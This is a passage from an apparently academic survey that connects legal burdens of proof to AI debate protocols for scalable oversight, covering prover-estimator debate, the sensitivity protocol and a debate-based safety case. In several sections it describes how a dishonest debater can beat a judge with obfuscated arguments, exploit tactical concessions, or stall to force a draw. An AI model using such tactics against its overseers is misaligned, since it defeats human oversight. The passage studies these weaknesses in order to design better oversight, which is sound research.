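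- The *tactical burden* falls on whichever party would probably lose if the argument stopped now. No rule assigns it, and it can change hands any number of times.

The first two can fall on different parties, as the table shows for a murder trial and a dispute over a contract.

| Issue | Who must produce evidence | Who must persuade |
|---|---|---|
| Murder: killing and intent | Prosecution | Prosecution |
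| Murder: self-defence | Defence | Prosecution, that it was not self-defence |
| Contract: offer and acceptance | Claimant | Claimant |
| Contract: the defendant was insane when she accepted | Defendant | Defendant |

If the evidence of self-defence is evenly balanced, the accused goes free. If the evidence of insanity is evenly balanced, the contract stands.

The tactical burden moves during the murder trial. Once the prosecution has proved the killing and the intent, the defence will lose unless it responds. It calls a witness who says the victim threatened the accused with a knife. Now the prosecution risks losing, so it calls a second witness, who says the accused had time to run away. The defence replies that this witness is a friend of the victim. The prosecution keeps the burden of persuasion throughout.

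An argument graph can represent the burden of persuasion. The party with this burden meets it if the grounded extension contains an argument for their claim when the debate ends. The other party only has to keep the claim undecided. In the version of Paul and Olga's dispute where the brochure and the magazine contradict each other, Paul's claim that the car is safe and Olga's claim that it is not safe are both undecided, so whichever of them has the burden of persuasion loses.

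The usual game for the grounded extension can't handle the contract dispute, because one player is the proponent throughout and every unresolved doubt counts against that player. The claimant would lose whenever the evidence of insanity was evenly balanced. Prakken therefore changed the game in 2001 so that it takes as input a list of who must prove each proposition. Prakken and Sartor point out that a feature of the law led to a change in the logic here, whereas researchers usually apply an existing logic to the law.

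### Presumptions and silence

A presumption is a proposition the decision-maker accepts without proof until someone rebuts it. The presumption of innocence is the best-known example. Theorists agree on little beyond this core idea, and Walton observes in *Presumption, Burden of Proof and Lack of Evidence* that no theory of presumption is widely accepted.

*The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof* (Gordon, Prakken and Walton, 2007) sorts the premises of an argument into three types, according to who has to support them and when. The speaker has to support an *ordinary premise* from the start. An *assumption* holds until the other side questions it, and then the speaker has to support it. An *exception* would defeat the argument if true, but the other side has to produce evidence for it. A legal presumption is stronger than an assumption because questioning it is not enough to overturn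 it.

A speaker who argues from expert opinion has to show that the person cited is an expert in the field and really said what the speaker reports. Gordon and colleagues treat the expert's credibility and the existence of supporting evidence as assumptions. They treat the expert's unreliability and disagreement from other experts as exceptions, because finding one instance of unreliability is easier than proving that there are none. In general, the burden of production should fall on the party with better access to the evidence. In an AI debate about an experiment that only one system ran, that system would have to produce the records.

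Prakken and Sartor report that in Dutch and Italian civil procedure, the judge must accept a factual claim that the other party doesn't contest, even without evidence. Dutch law also requires a defendant to raise any exception at the first possible stage. A similar rule for AI debate would stop a debater from saving a new argument for the last turn, when nobody can answer it.

### Asking why, and disputing who must answer

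In a dialogue system, asking *why p* places a burden of production on the speaker who claimed p, who has to give grounds or retract. Prakken calls this an obligation only in a loose sense, since a participant's one strict duty is to make some legal move on its turn. Many protocols let speakers postpone an answer or ignore a challenge that has become irrelevant.

Challenging a claim takes few words. If Paul supports p with q, Olga can ask why q, and then ask for the grounds of his next answer, without end. A debater with a limited number of words could spend them all answering one-word questions. Gordon and colleagues describe one view on which asking such a question is enough to suspend the argument until the speaker replies, and another on which the questioner first needs some evidence. Their premise types let a designer choose between these views for each kind of question.

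A speaker may also deny having to answer. Suppose Olga asks why Paul's car is safe, and he replies that it has passed its inspection, so she has to show that it is unsafe. Prakken calls such a reply a point of order. Participants can then argue about the burden of proof in a separate dialogue and bring the result back to the main one. Walton discusses such exchanges as metadialogues in *Burden of Proof, Presumption and Argumentation*. Olga might object that the inspection certificate has expired, which attacks Paul's argument about the burden but leaves open whether the car is safe. In Carneades, the outcome of the side dispute would change the premise's type or standard of proof, and the model would then re-evaluate the original arguments.

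A side dispute over who bears the burden of proof can also end undecided, and arguing about who bears the burden in that dispute would start another. A protocol therefore needs a fixed default at some level. For AI debate, it would be simplest to assign the burden before the debate starts, because a debater that is losing on the facts has an incentive to argue about procedure.

### Standards of proof

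Carneades has three standards of proof. Call an argument usable if all its premises hold.

- *Scintilla of evidence*: there is at least one usable argument for the claim.
- *Best argument*: some usable argument for the claim outranks every usable argument against it.
- *Dialectical validity*: there is a usable argument for the claim and none against it.

The model needs only a ranking of the arguments, but numbers make the comparison easier to follow. Suppose a crash test with weight 0.7 supports the claim that a car is safe, and newspaper reports with weight 0.5 oppose it. The table also includes a stricter version of the second standard, based on a suggestion from Prakken and Sartor. In this version, one argument outranks another only if it is stronger by a set margin, here 0.3.

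| Standard | "The car is safe" | "The car is not safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Scintilla of evidence | Accepted | Accepted |
| Best argument | Accepted | Not accepted |
| Best argument, with a margin of 0.3 | Not accepted | Not accepted |
| Dialectical validity | Not accepted | Not accepted |

The weakest standard accepts both a claim and its denial, so it can't settle a dispute, but it works as a test for the burden of production. Gordon and colleagues prove that the best-argument and dialectical-validity standards never accept both. Under either standard, both the claim and its denial may fail, and then the burden of persuasion decides the outcome. Dialectical validity would work badly for AI debate, because a debater could block any claim by maintaining one weak objection. Gordon and colleagues do not claim that their standards capture the legal ones, and they leave "beyond reasonable doubt"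 to future research.

### The same evidence, with the burden reversed

Gordon and colleagues apply the model to a killing in which the defendant pleads self-defence. The defence accepts that he killed the victim with malice. One witness testifies that the victim attacked the defendant with a knife, and another that the defendant had time to run away. Suppose the two testimonies are equally strong.

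In a criminal trial, the prosecution has to persuade the jury that a killing was not self-defence. A plea of self-defence therefore succeeds unless the argument against it outranks the argument for it. If neither outranks the other, the murder charge fails.

In a civil case about the same killing, the defendant has to persuade the court that he acted in self-defence. The plea succeeds only if the argument for it outranks the argument against it. Here it does not, so the defendant loses.

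The two cases differ only in which party needs the stronger argument. The witnesses, the strength of their testimony, and how much stronger that argument must be in the model are the same. Real criminal trials also apply a higher standard than civil ones, which makes the difference larger. If the second testimony were clearly stronger, the plea would fail in both cases. The burden of persuasion matters when the evidence is close, and an overseer is likely to meet many close cases if the judge understands the subject poorly.

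### The defaults in the 2020 debate rules

The rules that Barnes and colleagues developed at OpenAI include several defaults that act as burdens of proof. If one debater makes an argument and the other can't point to a flaw in it, the judge treats the argument as correct. This puts a burden of production on the critic, who has to say which step is wrong. The default saves the judge from weighing two long cases against each other, and it protects an honest debater from vague complaints. But it also benefits a dishonest debater whose argument is too large or confusing for anyone to find the flaw, which Barnes and colleagues regarded as an unsolved problem.

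Another default is for the judge to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest, and so to decide a debate by catching the other in a lie. The judge counts any claim that both debaters accept as true, since the honest one would not have accepted a falsehood. As in Dutch civil procedure, each debater must contest what it disputes. The inference holds only if the honest debater is right as well as sincere. If both debaters share a mistake, neither has to prove it, and the judge treats it as fact. The agreement traps in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues show how readily a judge can accept a wrong answer on which two models agree.

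Barnes and colleagues knew that the assumption of honesty might be false. They argued that this does not affect which strategy is best, provided that honest play beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time. How the judge rules between two liars is then irrelevant, because neither is playing as well as it could. But they doubted that training would get debaters to play that well. Early in training, both systems may be partly dishonest, and if the judge reliably rewards only complete honesty, they gain nothing by becoming slightly more honest. In a debate between two such systems, the one that exposes the other's lie first may win.

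Barnes and colleagues were more openly dissatisfied with the default for conceded objections. If a debate ends early because the debaters have conceded every objection, the judge is to assume that each one would more likely than not have held up. They were "pretty sure" this was wrong, because debaters may concede for tactical reasons. Suppose the winner of the next round wins the debate, and an honest debater has an 85 per cent chance of winning if she concedes an objection and an 80 per cent chance of refuting it if she challenges it. She should concede. The judge then assumes the objection is probably sound, although it had only a 20 per cent chance of succeeding.

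The burden of persuasion is less explicit in these rules. At the end, the judge decides whether a claim with an objection is more accurate and helpful than the claim alone. Taken literally, this puts the burden on the objector, who loses if the two seem equally good. It also gives the dishonest debater an advantage, because under the 2020 rules he chooses which challenged objection to debate next. If he picks one of the honest debater's objections, she has to persuade the judge.

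### A judge who may return "not proven"

A judge who has to choose one of two answers will sometimes reward a debater for being slightly more convincing when neither has established much. The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* instead describes a judge who should favour an answer with high confidence only after getting a fully satisfactory reason to believe it. If debater A is clearer, more cooperative and answers every point, but has not made a comprehensive case, the judge may stay at 50–50.

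Letting the judge abstain protects the overseer from acting on a polished but unsupported answer, but it also changes the debaters' incentives. Suppose each debater's reward is the probability the judge assigns to its answer. A dishonest debater with an attractive but unsupported case earns close to 1 from a judge who feels obliged to choose, and 0.5 from one who abstains. However, a dishonest debater that is losing can also earn 0.5 by keeping the question unsettled. Barnes and colleagues worried about this strategy, in which a debater causes delay or confusion to force a draw.

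Counting "not proven" as a loss for the side with the burden would remove that side's incentive to obstruct, but it would strengthen the other side's incentive, since that side would win outright if the question stayed unsettled. It is also unclear who has the burden when the debaters defend different answers, as when Alice argues for Alaska and Bob for Bali, because both answers may be wrong. A designer could instead reward whichever debater made the better case, but let the overseer act on that debater's answer only if the case meets a higher standard.

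A language model acting as judge has to recognise when the evidence is insufficient. Linna and Linna describe models as notoriously poor at this, because they often express high confidence in wrong answers. Their assessment dates from 2025, and designers would need to measure how well calibrated their particular judge is. An overconfident judge would seldom return a third verdict of "undecided", even if the rules allowed it.

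### Acceptance only through passed checks

The protocol in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* puts the whole burden of proof on the AI system that makes a claim. A human reviewer questions the system, and only checks with a known error rate count as evidence. The reviewer rejects the claim if a check fails or if the allotted rounds run out. Rejection for running out of rounds amounts to "not proven", because it does not show that the claim is false.

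Let q be the greatest chance that a false claim passes a check that the reviewer carries out correctly, and c the least chance that the reviewer does carry it out correctly. In the worst case a botched check always passes, so a false claim passes with probability at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The evidence starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/q̄. The reviewer accepts the claim when the evidence reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest tolerated chance of accepting a false claim. The paper proves that the actual chance is at most δ, however the system adapts its answers.

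In one example, a reviewer tests a claimed product of two matrices by applying both sides of the equation to a random vector of zeros and ones, which avoids redoing the multiplication. A wrong product passes a check at most half the time, so q = 0.5. The example's assumptions imply that c is about 0.991 and q̄ is therefore about 0.504. With δ = 0.05, the evidence has to reach 20. It is about 15.5 after four passed checks and 30.7 after five, so the reviewer accepts after the fifth.

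A true claim must pass all five checks to be accepted. If the system answers adequately at least 99 per cent of the time, the chance of acceptance is at least (0.99 × 0.991)⁵, or about 91 per cent. Up to 9 per cent of true claims may therefore fail because of a poor answer or a reviewer's mistake. The table compares this with multiplying the matrices directly, for the same total effort.

| Review | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least |
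|---|---|---|
| Five random checks | 3.3% | 91.1% |
| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| One full multiplication, if half as demanding | 3.4% | 96.6% |

The full multiplication misses the 5 per cent target because the reviewer may make a mistake in such a long calculation. But the figures for mental effort are assumptions, and if the multiplication takes half the assumed effort, it meets the target and accepts more true claims than the five checks do.

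The method also depends on a false claim being fairly likely to fail each check. In the paper's other example, a conference schedule must meet a long list of requirements, and each round the reviewer checks one drawn at random from the full list. If the schedule fails only one of J requirements, each check finds the failure with probability 1/J. The reviewer then needs about 3J checks to reduce the chance of missing it to 5 per cent, which is more work than checking the whole list once.

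An opponent in a debate could do much better by pointing straight to the two overlapping sessions. But nobody can say in advance how often an opponent will find the flaw, so this kind of debate has no known error rate. The paper allows the reviewer to make a random check in some rounds, with a probability fixed beforehand, and to follow up suspicions in the others. Only the random checks need to support the guarantee. Most disputes in ordinary language have no such check, so the protocol can't certify anything about them.

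### Who should bear the burden for a risky action

Suppose an AI system proposes an action, such as changing the software that runs a hospital's records, and the debate is about whether it is safe. Let B be the benefit of going ahead if it is safe, H the harm if it is not, and p the probability that it is safe. Going ahead is worthwhile only if pB exceeds (1 − p)H, which means

p > H / (H + B).

The threshold is one half, as in a civil case, if the harm and the benefit are equal, and 95 per cent if the harm is 19 times the benefit. A debate that ends in a tie will rarely justify that much confidence, so the proposer should lose ties. The proposer also usually knows more about the plan than the judge, and by the principle Gordon and colleagues use, the party with better access to the evidence should have to produce it.

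The drawback is that the overseer also rejects some safe proposals, and it rejects more of them when unsafe ones are rarer. Suppose the five-check review rejects 8.9 per cent of safe proposals and accepts 3.3 per cent of unsafe ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, of which 100 are unsafe, it blocks about 97 unsafe proposals and 80 safe ones. If only 10 are unsafe, it blocks nearly all 10 but also about 88 safe proposals, or roughly nine for every unsafe one.

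Making the review longer can do more harm than good, because the reviewer may reject more true claims. In another example from the 2026 paper, each check catches at least 80 per cent of false claims when the reviewer performs it correctly, but the reviewer becomes slightly less reliable as the review goes on. After two checks, the chance of accepting a false claim is at most 4.5 per cent, and the chance of rejecting a true one is at most about 3 per cent. After eleven checks, the maximum chance of accepting a false claim falls to about one in 20 million, but the maximum chance of rejecting a true one rises to 20 per cent.

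The argument for putting the burden on the proposer also assumes that doing nothing is safe. If the proposed software change closes a security hole that attackers are already using, refusing it is the riskier choice. Always ruling against the proposer in a tie would then give the wrong result, so the designer has to compare the harms of acting and of waiting before deciding who bears the burden.

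## Arguments too large for either debater to check

The 2020 debate rules count an argument as correct if the opponent cannot point to a flaw in it. This is reasonable only if a competent opponent can find the flaw when there is one. Barnes and colleagues soon found a counterexample while Barnes was playing both sides of a physics debate about whether one pipe squirts water farther than another. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure the other side's argument was wrong, but she could not say which step failed.

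The team first called this the long-computation problem, then later in 2020, after more debates, called such arguments obfuscated. An obfuscated argument contains a flaw that neither debater can feasibly find, even if both know it is there.

### Why the critic cannot carry the whole burden

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with an example about prime numbers. Alice claims that a number hundreds of digits long is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She and her opponent, Bob, can quickly learn from a standard test that the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal the factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them. Alice divides the range of possible factors into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. At least one of these sub-claims is false, but Bob would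 have to factor the number to know which. Alice can then divide any interval he challenges in the same way.

Bob can argue from the test instead, and prove the test is reliable. Alice can then reply that his proof must contain a mistake somewhere, although she can't say where. The judge now has two long arguments, each with an opponent who insists it has a flaw but can't locate it. Every step the judge checks in Bob's argument will be right, and so will almost every step in Alice's.

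When an argument is too large for either debater to check, Alice can win with a false one if Bob, the critic, has to find the flaw. If Bob only has to assert that a flaw exists, he can defeat any long argument, including a sound one.

Barnes and colleagues found that they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and they saw no easy way to recognise them. They had expected that a sensible judge might distrust an argument like Alice's search through intervals. A judge can't identify these arguments by their length, because honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. For example, an expert may know something from experience with many cases, and an explicit argument that a layperson could follow may be far longer than the expert's own reasoning.

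In formal logic, Alice can defend a false claim F by picking a statement A that has an even chance of being true, then claiming both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these claims is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. She can split each of them in a similar way. After d rounds, she has 2ᵈ claims, one of which is false, and nobody has any reason to suspect one more than another.

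### How the chance of catching an error falls with depth

Barnes and colleagues also describe a debate in which Alice and Bob disagree about how many numbers in a large range have some property. Both can count exactly within a small block, and both happen to know the true total for the whole range, but they have only rough estimates for blocks of any size in between.

Suppose Alice claims a total that is 8 too high. She splits the range in half, estimates the count for each half, and spreads the excess evenly between them. Bob knows their sum is too high, but his estimates are too rough to show which half is wrong, so he chooses one at random. Alice does the same at each later split. The excess in the part still under debate falls from 8 to 4, then 2, then 1 on average. After that, most of the remaining parts contain no error, because counts are whole numbers.

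If the range contains 2ᵈ blocks and Alice has overcounted 8 of them by one, Bob reaches a false count with probability 8/2ᵈ.

| Splits | Blocks | Chance of catching Alice | Debates needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 100% | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 25% | 11 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.8% | 382 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.0008% | about 393,000 |

Each extra split halves Bob's chance of finding the error, because he has to guess which half contains it. The debate barely reduces the overseer's work, since checking blocks at random would do equally well. In the prime-counting debate under the 2018 rules, Bob could always work out which half was wrong, so 100 splits were enough for a range of 2¹⁰⁰ numbers.

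Barnes and colleagues concluded that an overseer can trust only arguments in which random checking would expose an error. Doubly-efficient debate relies on arguments that are short enough to check completely. Prover-estimator debate and the sensitivity protocol rely on robust arguments, meaning ones whose conclusion is wrong only if many of their parts are wrong.

### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* removes the repeated splitting. In the basic version:

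1. Alice writes out her whole argument in steps that a person could check.
2. Bob either accepts it or points to one step.
3. The judge checks that step and nothing else.

Alice can't hide a flaw, because Bob can check each step. In the primes example, she would have to check every possible factor to show that none divides the number, and she could never finish.

The guarantee covers any argument that people could verify by reading it in full. The honest side needs only slightly more computation than carrying out the argument requires, and it wins even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with the argument's length.

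People sometimes disagree about whether a step is right, so another version attaches a probability to each step. The paper's example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study because of a flaw in its method, and says there is a 75 per cent chance that a human rater would agree with her about the flaw. If Bob challenges her, raters examine the study, and Alice wins if close to three quarters agree.

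This version works only if small errors in the probabilities don't add up to a large one. If every probability shifts by at most δ, the probability of a given final answer must shift by at most Kδ. The number of human judgements grows with K², and K can be as large as roughly T for an argument of T steps. Even with K = 1, the published protocol needs millions of ratings of the disputed step and guarantees the honest side only a 60 per cent chance of winning, though repetition can raise this.

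In theory, the amount the judge must read is not the main obstacle. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that a judge must read to decide a problem correctly. If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits, because a judge who reads at most ℓ bits can choose from only about 2^ℓ different ones. The method in which Bob points to a faulty logic gate comes close to this minimum whenever a small circuit can solve the problem. Showing that some problem in NP needs even log₂ n + 6 bits would prove that its circuits need at least 8n gates, and the best such bound known at the time was about 5n. However, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume all-powerful debaters and do not count how much the debaters write, whereas obfuscated arguments arise because real debaters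 have limits.

Doubly-efficient debate stays within those limits but requires Alice to write out her whole argument. To defend a large change to a program, she would have to document how and why every part of the code works. The 2018 proposal was attractive because debaters could explore a small part of an argument too large for anyone to write out.

### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate keeps the repeated splitting but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, defends an answer, and Bob, the estimator, only says how likely claims are to be true.

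1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the claim in question is true. Alice earns a small reward that depends on how much probability he gives her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob estimates how likely the sub-claims are to be true, alone and in combination. His estimates imply a new probability for the claim they came from. Alice gains if it has moved in the direction she predicted and loses if it has moved the other way.
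4. Alice picks a sub-claim, and the debate returns to step 2 with higher stakes.
5. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's new estimates.

In the example about primes, suppose the debate goes through three splits, each into ten intervals that are equally likely to contain the smaller factor. Bob gives Alice's answer no chance of being right, so she earns nothing at the start. At each split, he gives each interval a one-in-ten chance of containing the factor, so the final interval gets a chance of one in 1,000. If Alice bets that this interval contains no factor, she gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the other. She therefore gains nothing on average unless she knows something about where the factor is.

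Bob could try the same tactic against a sound argument. If a conclusion depends on all of 99 steps, he can claim that exactly one step is wrong, which would make the conclusion certainly false, and put the chance of an error at about 1 per cent for each step. Because every step is in fact correct, each of his estimates is off by only about 1 percentage point, and Alice can gain little by betting against it.

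Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need a condition they call stability. A decomposition is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the answer to the main claim changes with probability at most ρε. This must hold for every ε, however the errors are correlated. A claim that needs all of its q sub-claims has ρ = q. The original 2025 preprint defined stability differently, which led to an error in its main theorem. Chen, Li and Xun found and corrected the error and joined the paper as authors.

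The corrected theorem has two parts, for a debate with d rounds of splitting:

- If Alice knows the answers to the sub-claims and her decomposition is ρ-stable, she can secure an average reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever Bob does.
- For any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that limits her average reward to that same amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small margin.

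Only the first part requires stability. Alice may lose when defending a true claim that has no stable decomposition, but instability gives a false claim no advantage.

The second part requires a lot of computation. The bound on the size of Bob's strategy contains the factor 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of sub-claims in each split, and with ten sub-claims this factor is already about a billion. The proof also constructs his strategy using the true answers, which nobody has, so it shows that a good enough Bob exists but not that training will find him.

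### The sensitivity protocol

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen replace Bob's estimates with a simpler task. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. The debaters agree in advance how the sub-claims determine the main claim, for example by majority. Bob wins at once if he shows that small errors in the sub-claims could change whether the main claim holds. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random, in a way described below, and the debate continues on that one. After d rounds, the judge checks the last sub-claim, and Alice wins if she was right about it.

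The paper's example is a claim in a social science study that a certain statistical assumption is justified. Suppose everyone agrees to accept the claim if a majority of 99 published papers are sound and support it. Alice says that 66 of them meet both conditions. If there is no majority, at most 49 do, so Alice must be wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Even if Bob knows nothing about the papers, he can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17 in 66 chance, slightly more than one in four, of finding an error.

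Now suppose Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support the claim. If she is wrong about just one of them, she loses the majority, but checking one of the 50 at random has only a 2 per cent chance of finding the error. The protocol therefore sets a limit, ρ, on how sensitive a claim may be to errors. In this example, the sensitivity is the number of papers Alice counts divided by the number that would have to be wrong to overturn the majority.

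| Papers Alice counts as support | Errors needed to overturn the majority | Bob's chance of finding one, at least | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 2.6 |

With a limit of 4, Alice loses immediately if she counts fewer than 66 papers.

For other ways of combining sub-claims, the paper uses a measure called fractional block sensitivity, which equals the ρ in the definition of stability. Each sub-claim i gets a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that every set of errors large enough to overturn the claim has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity ρ is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. Using the weights that give this minimum, Bob picks sub-claim i with probability tᵢ/ρ. If Alice's claim is false, her errors form a set that overturns it, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. In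 the majority example, each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17. In a proof that needs all of its 99 steps, any single error is enough, so each step gets a weight of 1 and the sensitivity is 99.

If Bob lands on a false sub-claim, Alice has to defend it in the next round, where he again has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking an error. Over d rounds,

P(Alice loses) ≥ 1/ρᵈ whenever her original answer is wrong.

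With ρ = 4 and five rounds, Alice has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of losing a debate when her answer is false. Under the theorem's assumptions, an honest Alice never loses, so one loss is enough to expose a false answer. Running 3,067 debates gives at least a 95 per cent chance of such a loss. With 99 sub-claims at each split, the full tree would have about 9.5 billion final sub-claims.

The guaranteed chance of a catch still shrinks exponentially with depth. In the counting example, each split has only two parts and a sensitivity of 2, well within the limit, but after 20 splits the guaranteed chance is less than one in a million.

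### What the two guarantees promise

The sensitivity protocol makes honesty a dominant strategy, meaning it is best for a debater whatever the other one does. An honest Alice with a sufficiently insensitive argument wins whatever strategy Bob uses. Bob's method of picking sub-claims depends only on the structure of Alice's argument, so it works against any strategy she chooses. The guarantee holds for each question separately.

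Prover-estimator debate has a weaker guarantee, which applies to a Stackelberg equilibrium. In this equilibrium, one player commits to a strategy first, choosing it with the other's best response in mind. Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's in complicated ways, so he has to adapt whenever hers changes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend training Bob several times for every update to Alice. Under the conditions of their result, Alice answers all but a small fraction of questions correctly, but a particular answer may still be wrong.

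In theory, the dominant-strategy guarantee is clearly better. The paper introducing the sensitivity protocol predicts that it will make training more stable, but does not train any models with the protocol. Two difficulties seem likely in practice.

The guarantee for Alice applies only when she has an argument within the limit. Suppose exactly 55 of the 99 papers support the claim. The claim is true, but if Alice says 55, she loses because her argument is too sensitive. If she exaggerates and says 66, Bob picks one of the 11 false ones only a sixth of the time, so exaggerating is her better strategy in a single one-round debate. Over 17 debates, Bob has about a 95 per cent chance of catching her at least once, so the overseer has to repeat debates and take every loss seriously.

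The other difficulty is that judges make mistakes, whereas the theorem treats human judgement as the definition of the right answer. If judges err on 1 per cent of final sub-claims, an honest Alice loses about one debate in 100. With five rounds and ρ = 4, the theorem guarantees only that a dishonest Alice loses at least about one in 1,000. A single loss would therefore no longer prove dishonesty, and even thousands of debates might not be enough to tell an honest Alice from a dishonest one.

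### The limit for protocols that only ask questions

A better protocol of the same kind could not use many fewer human answers. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves a lower bound for every protocol that treats human judgement as a black box, using its answers without inspecting how they are reached. If each split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the final questions are all different, then after d rounds a checker needs at least (1 − 2e)ρᵈ answers to be right with probability 1 − e. With ρ = 4, five rounds and an error rate e of 5 per cent, the checker needs at least 922 answers.

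The bound holds even if Bob is honest, cooperates with the judge and sees the whole tree of sub-claims. Whatever questions the two of them tend to ask, some set of changed answers would reverse the conclusion while mostly avoiding those questions. They would then see the same answers with or without the changes, so they could not tell the two cases apart.

Earlier theoretical work on debate also treated human judgement as a black box, so the paper argues that getting past this limit requires dropping that assumption. Classical results on interactive proofs avoid treating the procedure that checks the answer as a black box by using its code. The paper considers it implausible that anyone could do the same with human judgement.

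Robust arguments may not need an opponent. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) presents protocols in which one AI system proves its answer to a verifier that can consult human judgement. Some of these protocols require the answer to stay the same when a small fraction of the judgements are wrong, which is a special case of low sensitivity. Others require the judgements to follow a simple algebraic pattern, which real human judgements seem unlikely to do. Unlike the sensitivity protocol, they also need the full computation to be specified at the start.

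### A change in who must show what

None of these papers describes its protocol in terms of burdens of proof. The table is an interpretation that compares them in those terms.

| Protocol | What Alice must show | What Bob must show | If neither can find the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated splitting, with Bob choosing | A defence of whatever Bob challenges | Which sub-claim is false | Alice usually wins |
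| Doubly-efficient debate | Every step, in a form people can check | One wrong step | Should not happen, since Bob can check every step |
| Prover-estimator debate | Where Bob's estimates are wrong | Estimates that Alice cannot profitably bet against | Bob wins on average |
| Sensitivity protocol | An argument that tolerates errors in its parts | That the argument is too sensitive; otherwise nothing | Alice wins most single debates but loses over enough repetitions |

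On this reading, all three remedies move part of the burden from the critic to the side making the claim. Doubly-efficient debate gives Alice a burden of production for every step. Prover-estimator debate comes closest to giving her the burden of persuasion, because Bob can win with general doubt unless she can show where it is misplaced. The sensitivity protocol adds a requirement that ordinary burdens of proof lack, since Alice can lose even if every statement in her argument is true.

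### Questions without stable decompositions

Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect stability to hold where people weigh many uncertain pieces of evidence, as in empirical science and law. They expect it to fail for mathematical proofs, which one wrong step can invalidate. They suggest that debaters give computer-checkable proofs of mathematical sub-claims and use prover-estimator debate for the rest.

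Many practical questions fall between these two. In a legal contract, one misplaced comma can cost millions, so the claim that a contract says what its author intended may depend on every passage. Software can also fail because of a single line. For code, Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose that Alice supply enough tests to make it likely that the program works even if Bob doubts each individual test. This could work for ordinary behaviour, but it seems much less promising for showing that a program has no security hole, because an attacker needs only one and the tests may all miss it.

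More generally, a claim that something contains no error, no hidden instruction or no sabotage is true only if every part is free of it. Splitting such a claim part by part makes the answer as sensitive as possible to each part. Overseers of AI systems will often want to check claims like these. Some of the claims may have another, stable decomposition, but nobody has a general method for finding one. Close calls, such as the 55 papers out of 99, are also unstable, even when the evidence is of the right kind.

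### How the 2025 safety case depends on stability

A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* outlines one for an AI agent that does AI research for its developer in an offline data centre. It has four main claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible.
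2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers only in a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low while the agent is in use.
4. The agent cannot cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

Stability is part of the sketch's second claim. The sketch compares debate with an imaginary process that follows every possible argument and counterargument and asks a judge about each branch. It assumes that this process would mostly reach the truth, but the process would be far too large to run. Debate training can only approximate it, so the developer also has to show stability, meaning that slightly different probabilities along the way would not change the answers. The sketch leaves the space for this evidence blank because it was unclear how to support the requirement.

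They point out that safety does not strictly require stability, because prover-estimator debate should return no answer to an unstable question. But an agent that often gives no answer is not much use. The sketch proposes testing each finished research paper with repeated debates on questions such as whether it contains any untrue claims. For a paper with 200 claims, checking claim by claim gives a sensitivity of 200. The developer would have to find a more stable way to divide the question or settle for a less demanding question.

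The sketch also suggests that future research look for a protocol that does not need stability. The black-box lower bound makes that unlikely for protocols that only put questions to human judges, unless the tree of sub-claims is small enough to search. Two of the sketch's other suggestions remain open: turning an unstable process into a stable one that gives nearly the same answers, and training for honesty instead of correctness.

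## When a dialogue ends, stalls or reaches agreement

Prover-estimator debate and the sensitivity protocol both stop after a set number of rounds, whatever the debaters still have to say. Many dialogue systems set no such limit, so their designers have to work out whether a dialogue will end at all, and what its ending is worth. Four properties are easy to confuse:

- *Termination*: the dialogue reaches a point where nobody has a legal move.
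- *Resolution*: the original conflict is settled, because one side gives in or because the rules or a judge name a winner.
- *Agreement*: the participants finish with the same view of the claim.
- *Agreement on the truth*: their shared view is also correct.

A debate that runs out of turns may end without resolving anything. A court can resolve a case while the parties still disagree. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, the two expert models nearly always agreed, but often on a wrong answer.

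### The endless "why?"

The basic moves of a persuasion dialogue allow it to run forever, because one speaker can answer each reason the other gives with another "why?". Prakken observes that designers can generally prove a dialogue will end only if speakers must draw their premises from a fixed set, which may be the agreed background knowledge or the speakers' own beliefs.

In *An analysis of formal inter-agent dialogues*, Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud (2002) proved that dialogues end under three simple protocols, one each for information-seeking, inquiry and persuasion. Their agents have finitely many beliefs, and neither agent may make exactly the same move twice. Suppose Bob challenges a premise, q, that Wilma believes without further grounds. She can only answer with q itself. Bob would then have to challenge q again, which the rules forbid, so the dialogue ends.

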